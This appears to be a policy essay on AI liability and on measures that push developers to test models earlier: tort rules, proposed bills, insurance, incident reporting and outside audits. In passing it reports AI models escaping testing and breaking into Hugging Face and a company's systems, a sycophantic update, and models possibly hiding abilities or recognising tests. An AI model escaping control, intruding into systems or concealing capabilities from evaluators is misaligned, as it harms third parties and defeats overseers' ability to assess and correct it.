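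By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't use the defence for ordinary false medical advice, because it is well known that models sometimes give it. This would be true even if no test could have found the particular question that triggered the error. The defence would protect the developer only against a kind of failure that nobody knew about. Publishing the first evidence of a new kind of failure could therefore remove the defence for every developer, including the one that published it.

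Countries can make manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the 1985 rules. A country that adds new restrictions on the defence that a defect was undiscoverable has to limit them to particular types of product and justify them in the public interest.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on negligence claims, the AI Liability Directive, which it withdrew in 2025. The directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. That might have helped people with losses outside the product rules, such as those from discrimination. But it left national law to decide whether to compensate financial loss caused by negligence, so it wouldn't have helped the woman with the tax penalties if she lived in a country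 that doesn't.

### Proposals in the United States

Ramakrishnan proposes a smaller change, which courts could make without new legislation. If a model has clearly malfunctioned, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could still find for the developer. Many US states already accept an obvious malfunction as evidence of a defect in product cases, and negligence law has a similar rule for accidents that normally happen only when someone is careless.

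He suggests two ways to define a malfunction. One is behaviour that would be seriously unlawful and harmful if a person did it, such as fraud. The other is behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety. A chatbot that encourages a user to kill someone would meet both definitions.

The rule is meant partly for victims who can't find an expert witness. People who understand the newest models often work for the developers, used to work for them or own shares in them, and independent testers rely on the developers for access. Suppose a victim has an even chance of winning $300,000 with expert evidence that costs $200,000. The victim would lose $50,000 on average, before lawyers' fees. If the victim could go to trial without the expert and still have a 40% chance of winning, the claim would be worth $120,000 on average before fees.

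The malfunction rule wouldn't help much with subtle errors, such as a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the victim would still have to prove what caused the injury. But because the rule is part of negligence law, it could apply to models a company uses only internally. Product liability normally covers only products supplied to others, so it might not cover a research model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's did before breaking into Hugging Face.

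The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, wants state legislatures to go further. In July 2026 it published a model bill, Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, with these main provisions:

- The most capable AI models count as products, and their developers as manufacturers. A developer can't avoid liability by arguing that the model acted autonomously.
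- Courts consider how well the developer tested the model before release, including whether the testers were independent and whether anyone tested again after major changes.
- Developers keep test results, incident reports and logs for six years. If records are missing, the court may assume that they would have supported the victim.
- Any company in the chain whose conduct helped cause the harm can owe the victim the full amount, and contracts that make deployers cover the developer's liability are void.

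Suppose a court finds a developer 70% responsible for a $1 million injury and a small deployer 30%, and the deployer is bankrupt. Under the bill, the victim could collect the full $1 million from the developer. If each company owed only its own share, the victim would lose $300,000. The ban on passing liability to deployers would affect the final split of costs less, because the developer could still raise its prices.

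The rule about missing records would make it risky for a developer to keep few records, but the developer would still have an incentive not to investigate problems that no standard test covers.

Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the same year, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about those systems. The RISE Act's approach resembles making the surgeon liable in the model by De Chiara and colleagues, so it would work best where professionals can judge a system's accuracy.

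Congress has passed neither bill, and each will lapse unless it passes before the session ends in early January 2027. After the summer's incidents with AI agents, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's attorney general wants a state law with heavy fines and payments to victims when chatbots are involved in crimes.

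### Objections to wider liability

Critics worry that more liability would discourage useful AI. The history of medical implants supports this concern, since DuPont and other suppliers left that market after lawsuits over a product they hadn't designed. The same could happen under the Future of Life Institute's bill, which covers companies that host other people's models. A site such as Hugging Face could face claims over a model it didn't train, but only if its own conduct helped cause the harm.

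In the study of damage caps, by contrast, patents on medical instruments fell when doctors faced less liability. The effect on AI would probably depend on who is liable. Liability for tests it could have run gives a developer a reason to improve its testing, but a distant supplier that is liable for something it can't control mainly has a reason to leave the market. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because it lets a court weigh a model's benefits to other people.

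Open-weight models present a harder problem. Under the bill, a developer isn't liable for harm caused by an unforeseeable alteration to its model, but it is liable if it should have known that the release would make the alteration possible. Developers know that people remove safeguards from open-weight models, so they would remain liable for much of the resulting harm. Some would stop publishing weights, and outside researchers would lose a way to study their models.

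One reply is that developers choose whether to release the weights, while third parties who may be harmed have no say. If the law exempted open-weight models altogether, developers could avoid liability by choosing a form of release they can't reverse. The EU's exemption for non-commercial software is a compromise, but it depends on how the software is supplied, not on how dangerous it is.

The bill is harder to defend when applied to weights that are already public. It covers any harm that occurs after it takes effect, no matter when the developer released the model. A company that published weights in 2025 can't recall them, so liability in 2027 would compensate victims but couldn't change the decision to release. It could still encourage the company to publish warnings and fixes.

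Uncertain causation is a problem under every proposal. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 people with a certain illness would go to hospital in a given month anyway, and that a chatbot's bad advice raises this to 14. For each of the 14, the chance that the chatbot was responsible is 29%. If courts require proof that the chatbot was more likely than not responsible, the developer pays for none of the four extra cases, but if they presume causation, it pays for all 14, including the 10 that would have happened anyway.

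Paying each person 29% of their loss would make the developer pay the right total, but it would undercompensate the four people the chatbot harmed and compensate ten it didn't harm. Some courts have awarded damages in proportion to probability, mainly when a doctor's mistake reduced a patient's chance of recovery.

Plaintiffs in AI cases can sometimes offer more direct evidence of causation than statistics. A pill leaves no record of whether it caused a particular heart attack, but a chat log may show that the model recommended a dose and that the user took it an hour later. Logs are less helpful in suicide cases, because illness, family and other events may all have contributed, and the log shows only what the person chose to tell the chatbot about them.

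### Harm that never reaches a court

Most injured people don't sue. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined New York hospital records from 1984, found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. People harmed by AI may be even less likely to sue, since many won't know a model was involved. Thirty-three coordinated lawsuits are therefore very weak evidence of how many ChatGPT users have been harmed.

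The people who do sue aren't typical either. Lawyers who are paid only if they win prefer cases with severe injuries, clear records and a defendant that can pay. They are therefore more likely to take cases involving deaths or well-known developers than cases involving wrongly refused loans, small financial losses or companies that have since closed.

Settlements also hide how companies divide the cost. The Garcia settlement doesn't reveal what Character Technologies, Google or any insurer paid, or whether one company recovered money from another. Without this information, outsiders can't calculate how much of the harm the developer paid for, even in one of the best-known AI cases.

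## Measures that could bring discovery forward

Compensation usually comes long after the developer has decided how much to test. To change that decision, a measure has to make testing cheaper for the developer or make skipping it more expensive.

### How large the incentive has to be

In the original worked example, a developer that bears 30% of the harm would pay for $15 million of the $50 million. To that developer, testing is worth, in millions of dollars,

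0.1 × (15 − 3) = 1.2

The test costs $2 million, so the developer saves $0.8 million by skipping it, although testing would bring society a net gain of $2.7 million. Any one of three measures would change its choice:

| Measure | Size needed | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy for the test | Just over $0.8 million | Taxpayers |
| Penalty for not testing | An expected cost of just over $0.8 million | Developers that skip the test |
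| Higher damages | Just over 1.53 times what the developer pays now | Developers whose untested models do harm |

The last figure comes from solving 0.1 × (15*m* − 3) = 2 for the multiplier *m*. This multiplier raises the developer's share of the harm from 30% to 46%, the threshold in the original example.

A penalty for not testing has to allow for developers that escape notice. If a test costs $800,000 and a regulator catches one in four developers that skip it, the fine has to be more than $3.2 million to make testing the cheaper choice. A subsidy, however, also goes to developers that would have tested anyway. If it covers the full cost for ten developers and six would have tested without it, the government spends $8 million to get four extra tests, or $2 million each.

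All three measures have to be larger when the test is unreliable. If it finds the flaw only 60% of the time, the subsidy or expected penalty has to exceed $1.28 million, and the multiplier has to be about 2.4. The regulator or court would also have to estimate the chance of a flaw and the harm it could do, usually with less information than the developer has.

### Required testing and outside audits

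If the law requires developers to test before deployment, they have to test regardless of how much of the harm they would bear. They pay for the testing and probably pass some of the cost on to customers. The best supporting evidence comes from medicine, where companies more often had to recall AI devices that they hadn't validated on patients. Required testing still misses some problems, since about a third of new drugs needed a significant safety action after going through trials and being approved.

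Required tests work best for flaws that regulators already know about. A developer can train its model to pass a fixed test, as a bicycle maker could design brakes for the 150-pound rider specified in the US rule. Regulators can reduce this problem by changing the test questions and keeping some of them secret, but they still have to think of the right kind of question.

An outside audit can go further than a fixed test because the auditor can check whether the developer's conclusions follow from its evidence. Auditors need time and good access to do this. In June 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities without writing harder tasks.

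METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the next version, Mythos 5.1, and was not paid. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. Both evaluations concerned the model's ability to do AI research, not everyday flaws. Still, an outsider with two weeks and the developer's data is more likely to notice a weak argument than a failure that happens once in a million conversations.

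### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small share of users and expands access only if nothing serious goes wrong. The developer bears the cost of delayed sales. The first users, and third parties affected by what they do, bear the harm from any flaw that testing missed.

In the later-repair version of the worked example, the flaw does $15 million of harm in the 30 days before the developer fixes it. If only 1% of conversations went to the new model, the flaw would do $150,000 of harm in the same period.

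But the developer also sees only 1% as many failures. If a full release produces 100 a day, the small one produces 30 in the month instead of 3,000. If nobody would recognise the pattern until there had been 3,000 failures, the small release would run for more than eight years before anyone found the flaw, and would do the same $15 million of harm. Staged release therefore helps only if the developer watches the first users more closely than it could watch everyone.

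Support for staged release comes mostly from economic models, such as those of Gans and of Koh and Sanguanmoo. Staged release can fail if users in the small trial like the flaw, as they did with OpenAI's sycophantic update. The developer of an open-weight model has to run the stages on its own servers before releasing the weights, since it can't take them back.

### Damages that reflect the risk of a catastrophe

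A multiplier of 1.53 would be enough in the worked example because the developer can pay, but it wouldn't work for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes charging developers for that risk when a smaller accident happens.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $10 million of harm. It also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with $900 billion of damage that nobody could pay for. The expected unpaid damage is $9 million. To make the developer face that cost through the smaller accident, a court would have to add punitive damages of

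$9 million / 0.01 = $900 million

This is 90 times the compensation for the accident itself, and US courts rarely uphold punitive damages of even ten times compensation. Victims also usually have to prove negligence. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal, identifies these as the two main gaps in current law. Weil would apply strict liability and allow larger and more flexible punitive damages.

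The proposed punitive damages can influence developers before release only if developers believe that courts will award them. Weil suggests that legislators announce the rule before the first case arises, and that part of the damages go to an AI safety fund. Paying the money to a fund would also avoid giving one victim $900 million for a $10 million injury.

This multiplier applies whether or not the developer knew about the danger, so it gives the developer a reason to test. By contrast, in the earlier example of a developer that bears 60% of the harm, extra damages for knowing about a danger led it to skip the test.

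Developers could respond by preventing the small accidents and leaving the large risk alone. For example, a filter that halved the chance of the $10 million accident would cut the expected punitive damages from $9 million to $4.5 million, even if the chance of a catastrophe stayed the same. Weil accepts this problem in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The proposed answer is to scale the damages for an accident by how much preventing it would also reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

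A multiplier of this kind would be hard for a court to apply, because the court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened and how much a particular precaution would have changed that chance. No experiment or court record tests such a multiplier. The student experiments in Jena support only the weaker claim that people take more care when they have to pay for harm.

### Compulsory insurance and bonds

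Compulsory insurance ensures there is money to compensate victims, and it takes effect before release if developers need cover to launch. In Weil's more recent version, described in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the required cover increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages address uninsurable risks.

Trout argues that a broad insurance requirement covering routine accidents would do less good than a narrow one for catastrophes, with high limits and few ways around it. Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through a captive, an insurer that the developer itself owns, because no outsider would then have a reason to check the risk. Trout prefers a specialist insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers. Each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, so each would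 want the others to be careful, although rivals may be reluctant to show each other their systems.

Insurance wouldn't change the decision in the worked example if the developer bears only 30% of the harm because most victims never claim. The insurer would also pay for only 30%, so its expected payout on an untested model is $1.5 million. Even if the insurer covered a tested model for free, the developer would save $1.5 million in premiums but spend an average of $2.3 million on testing and repair. Compulsory insurance helps when developers can't pay for the harm they cause, but it must be combined with other measures when victims can't trace or prove that harm.

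A bond is a deposit that the developer loses if its model does harm. It doesn't need an insurer to price the risk, and the state can keep the money even if no victim claims it. If the bond is $50 million and the developer could earn five percentage points more by investing the money elsewhere, each year of the bond costs it $2.5 million. A regulator could therefore offer developers that test more than the missing $0.8 million by returning their bond a year early. But a deposit large enough to cover a catastrophe would keep out all but the richest companies.

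### Protection for internal safety findings

Some developers avoid testing because the results could help victims in court. A law could stop courts from using a developer's own safety research to award punitive damages. In the earlier example, this would bring the expected cost of testing from $3.2 million back to $2.9 million, below the $3 million cost of not testing. Victims would still receive ordinary compensation but would lose the punitive damages.

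American evidence law already gives narrow protection to companies that make repairs after an accident. A victim generally can't use the repair to prove that the company was negligent beforehand. The rule usually doesn't protect the investigation that led to the repair, and that investigation is what a developer's lawyers worry about.

Pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and those who do so promptly usually avoid penalties for unintentional violations. Trout and colleagues propose a similar voluntary, anonymised database for AI incidents, run by the US standards agency NIST. However, pilots mostly report their own mistakes and have a personal interest in safe flights, whereas a company has more to lose by reporting a flaw in its main product.

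Protection that is too broad could leave known flaws in place. Suppose secrecy made it so hard to prove a case that the developer bore only 5% of the harm. A $3 million repair that prevented $40 million of harm would then save the developer only $2 million, so it would not fix the flaw it had found. Legislators could reduce this risk by protecting only developers that promptly repair the flaw or report it to a regulator, and by keeping raw logs available to victims.

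Safe harbours protect only outside researchers. Employees need protection too, because they often know about a flaw first. California's SB 53 gives some of them whistleblower rights.

### A compensation fund with fees that vary by risk

A no-fault fund like the US vaccine programme could compensate people harmed by AI, but it would charge higher fees for riskier models instead of using that programme's flat tax. If the fees covered the full expected harm in the worked example, the fund would charge $5 million for the untested model and nothing for one that the developer had tested and repaired.

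If the fund replaces lawsuits, a discount of just over $2.3 million is enough to make the developer test, because testing and repair cost $2.3 million on average. If victims can still sue as they do now, just over $0.8 million is enough. Developers would pay the fees before release, and customers would bear part of them through higher prices.

A fund wouldn't help victims who never learn that AI was involved. Setting the fees is also difficult, because the administrator knows least about flaws that nobody has found. A developer could earn the discount for testing by running a cheap test that misses those flaws. US workers' compensation insurance bases many employers' premiums on past injury claims, but AI models change too quickly for past claims to be as useful in setting fees.

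### What AI laws require after an incident

Several laws now require AI developers to report serious failures to the authorities. The dates and deadlines for the American laws below come mainly from *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in The Paypers and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | What developers must do | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | January 2026 |
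| New York RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Pay for an independent audit | Every year | 2028 for audits |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Report serious incidents | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under a voluntary code) | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Report serious incidents and investigate them | 15 days, or less for deaths and damage to critical infrastructure | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |

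The last row reflects the delay that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 for the main high-risk rules, which were originally due in August of that year.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice usually wouldn't qualify. The EU's definition is broader and includes serious harm to one person's health.

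A report about one developer's model can reduce harm from the same flaw in another's. If the flaw in the second model does $500,000 of harm a day, warning its developer after three days instead of 15 could spare users and third parties $6 million of harm. This works only if the authority passes the warning on. California keeps the reports confidential and publishes anonymised summaries once a year, which is too slow to stop a failure already happening elsewhere.

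Incident reports do not help the first victims, because the reporting deadline starts only when the developer learns of the incident. One of Anthropic's models broke into a real company's systems in January 2026, but the break-in was discovered only in August, so a 72-hour deadline would have started then. A developer that monitors less also has less to report, as with software vendors under the EU's rules.

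The way Anthropic found that incident is more encouraging, because preparing to show records to an outsider led the company to a failure its own search had missed, though seven months late. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its staff found the missing transcripts while preparing records for METR. They then widened their search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and they found no other incident as serious. The false police tip, a milder case from July, still was not discovered until October.

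Annual audits in Illinois may have a similar effect, because developers will have to prepare for them. But a developer can release several models between audits, so the audits are better suited to checking how the company works than to catching a flaw in a particular model.

### Voluntary steps by developers

Companies can move faster than legislators. In late 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before anyone has settled what they should check the companies against.

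*Managing frontier AI risk* describes two reviews that OpenAI has introduced, one before a model moves from research to use by the company's own staff and another before public release. The earlier review matters because a model can harm third parties before the public can use it, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed.

The reviews use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A safety case requires the developer to explain why the risk is low, which can expose a missing test. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before certain kinds of major training run continue. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because engineers understand AI models much less well than they understand aircraft.

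In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

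Delaying a release by two weeks could help if the company uses the time for testing. At 200,000 test conversations a day, it would run 2.8 million, enough for a 94% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that occurs once in a million conversations. If nobody runs extra tests, the delay postpones the harm without making discovery more likely.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Anthropic's steps a move in the right direction, but not far enough. Forecasters at Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is a good reason to doubt that the delay slows the field much. It is weaker evidence on whether Anthropic will find more flaws, which depends on what its staff do with the time.

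In each case the delay hurts the developer and the customers who have to wait, and the developer can change its mind. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic had dropped its earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

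Amodei argues that good practices spread between companies, partly because new recruits tell the employers they turned down why they chose Anthropic. This may well happen for practices that are cheap or attract staff, but it is less likely for a long release delay, which can lose sales to rivals. Amodei also wants legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, which would reduce that disadvantage by binding competitors too.

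### What an outside review can establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic show unusually clearly what outsiders can and can't learn. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer didn't intend). Its stated limitations include the possibility that models hide some of their abilities or recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

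Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

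This result is useful even though both sides agree that the risk was low, because if safety depends mainly on limited capabilities, it could disappear with the next model. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would probably have been too optimistic.

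Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check the underlying data. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

More access led to a sharper finding the next month. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers another part of the same document and draws on extensive private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The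 public can therefore read the main conclusions but can't check most of the evidence behind them.

The better a reviewer is at finding problems, the more reassuring a favourable review is. If a model has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw, and reviewers approve 95% of sound models and 60% of flawed ones, a favourable review lowers the chance of a flaw only to about 6.6%. If they approve just 5% of flawed models, it lowers the chance to about 0.6%. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that current reviews are closer to the 60% case, though nobody has measured how often reviewers approve flawed models.

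An outside reviewer may also be too small or too dependent on the company to be an effective check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, only authority that Anthropic can revoke, and close social ties to AI companies. METR acknowledges these ties and shares a building with some of the companies' employees. Gyges thinks an accountant in that position would have to decline the job.

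In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's willingness to publish this unwelcome finding suggests that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic gives it. But reviewers who depend on a company's permission may still hesitate to reach the most damaging conclusion, and outsiders can't observe that hesitation.

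OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes an arrangement with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangement has rules on conflict-of-interest disclosure, cooling-off periods, dispute resolution and the publication of findings. Using several assessors makes it harder for one assessor's friendly relationship with the company to decide the outcome. A law that gave assessors a right of access would do more, because the company could no longer withdraw that access.

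### Objections

Delaying a useful system also harms people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. People harmed by a delay are even harder to identify than people harmed by a flaw, and they can't sue anyone for it.

Delaying a model's release to test it can easily cost more than the test saves. In the worked example, if the new model would bring its users $1 million of extra benefit a day, a three-day delay would wipe out society's $2.7 million gain from testing. If the flaw would instead do $200 million of harm, testing would remain worthwhile for a delay of up to 17 days.

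Testing can often delay a release by less time than the tests take, because developers can run many of them while they are still training a model or preparing to launch it. Most new models also replace one that people can already use, so users lose only the improvement while they wait. A developer can give early access to people with the most to gain, such as medical researchers, if their work doesn't carry the risk in question. Delay is a more serious concern when a test needs the finished model or when the model can do something earlier models can't.

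Critics also expect audits to become formalities. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can pick one that asks easy questions, and an auditor with a checklist may look no further once it is complete.

A regulator could test auditors by having an independent team train a model with ten hidden flaws and asking each auditor to find them. Finding eight would be better evidence of an auditor's ability than a long checklist. The planted flaws might be easier to find than natural ones, so the scores would probably overstate the auditors' ability, but they would still help to separate good auditors from bad ones. Regulators could also choose the auditor and pay it from a levy on developers.

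Finally, fixed costs fall more heavily on small companies. A $2 million test is 0.02% of annual revenue for a developer with $10 billion and 20% for one with $10 million. Large developers may therefore welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and with fewer competitors they could charge deployers more.

New York's law applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This exemption protects small companies, but a small developer can also release a dangerous model, and it is the least able to pay for the damage. For such models, it would be better to base the duty to test on what the model can do and subsidise testing for developers that can't afford it. Small deployers that build on a tested model should only have to check what they have changed.

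### Matching the measures to the problems

The measures differ most in the reason for late discovery that they address, so a country might need several of them.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Who pays first | Does it act before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy for testing | A worthwhile test costs the developer more than it saves | Taxpayers | Yes |
| Required testing and outside audits | Developers skip known tests or overstate their results | Developers | Yes, if release depends on them |
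| Staged release | Some flaws appear only in real use | Developers and the first users | Before full release |
| Damages multiplier | Many victims never claim, or a catastrophe would be too large to pay for | Developers, after harm | Only as a threat |
| Compulsory insurance or a bond | Developers can't pay for the harm they might cause | Developers | Yes, if release depends on it |
| Protection for internal findings | Developers fear that test results will help victims in court | Victims, who may lose evidence or damages | Yes |
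| Fund with fees that vary by risk | Victims can't prove which company was at fault | Developers, through fees | Yes, if fees reward testing |
| Incident reporting | Other models may have the same flaw | Developers and regulators | No for the first failure, sometimes for later ones |
| Voluntary reviews and delays | Launch dates leave too little time for testing | Developers and waiting customers | Yes, while the company keeps its promise |
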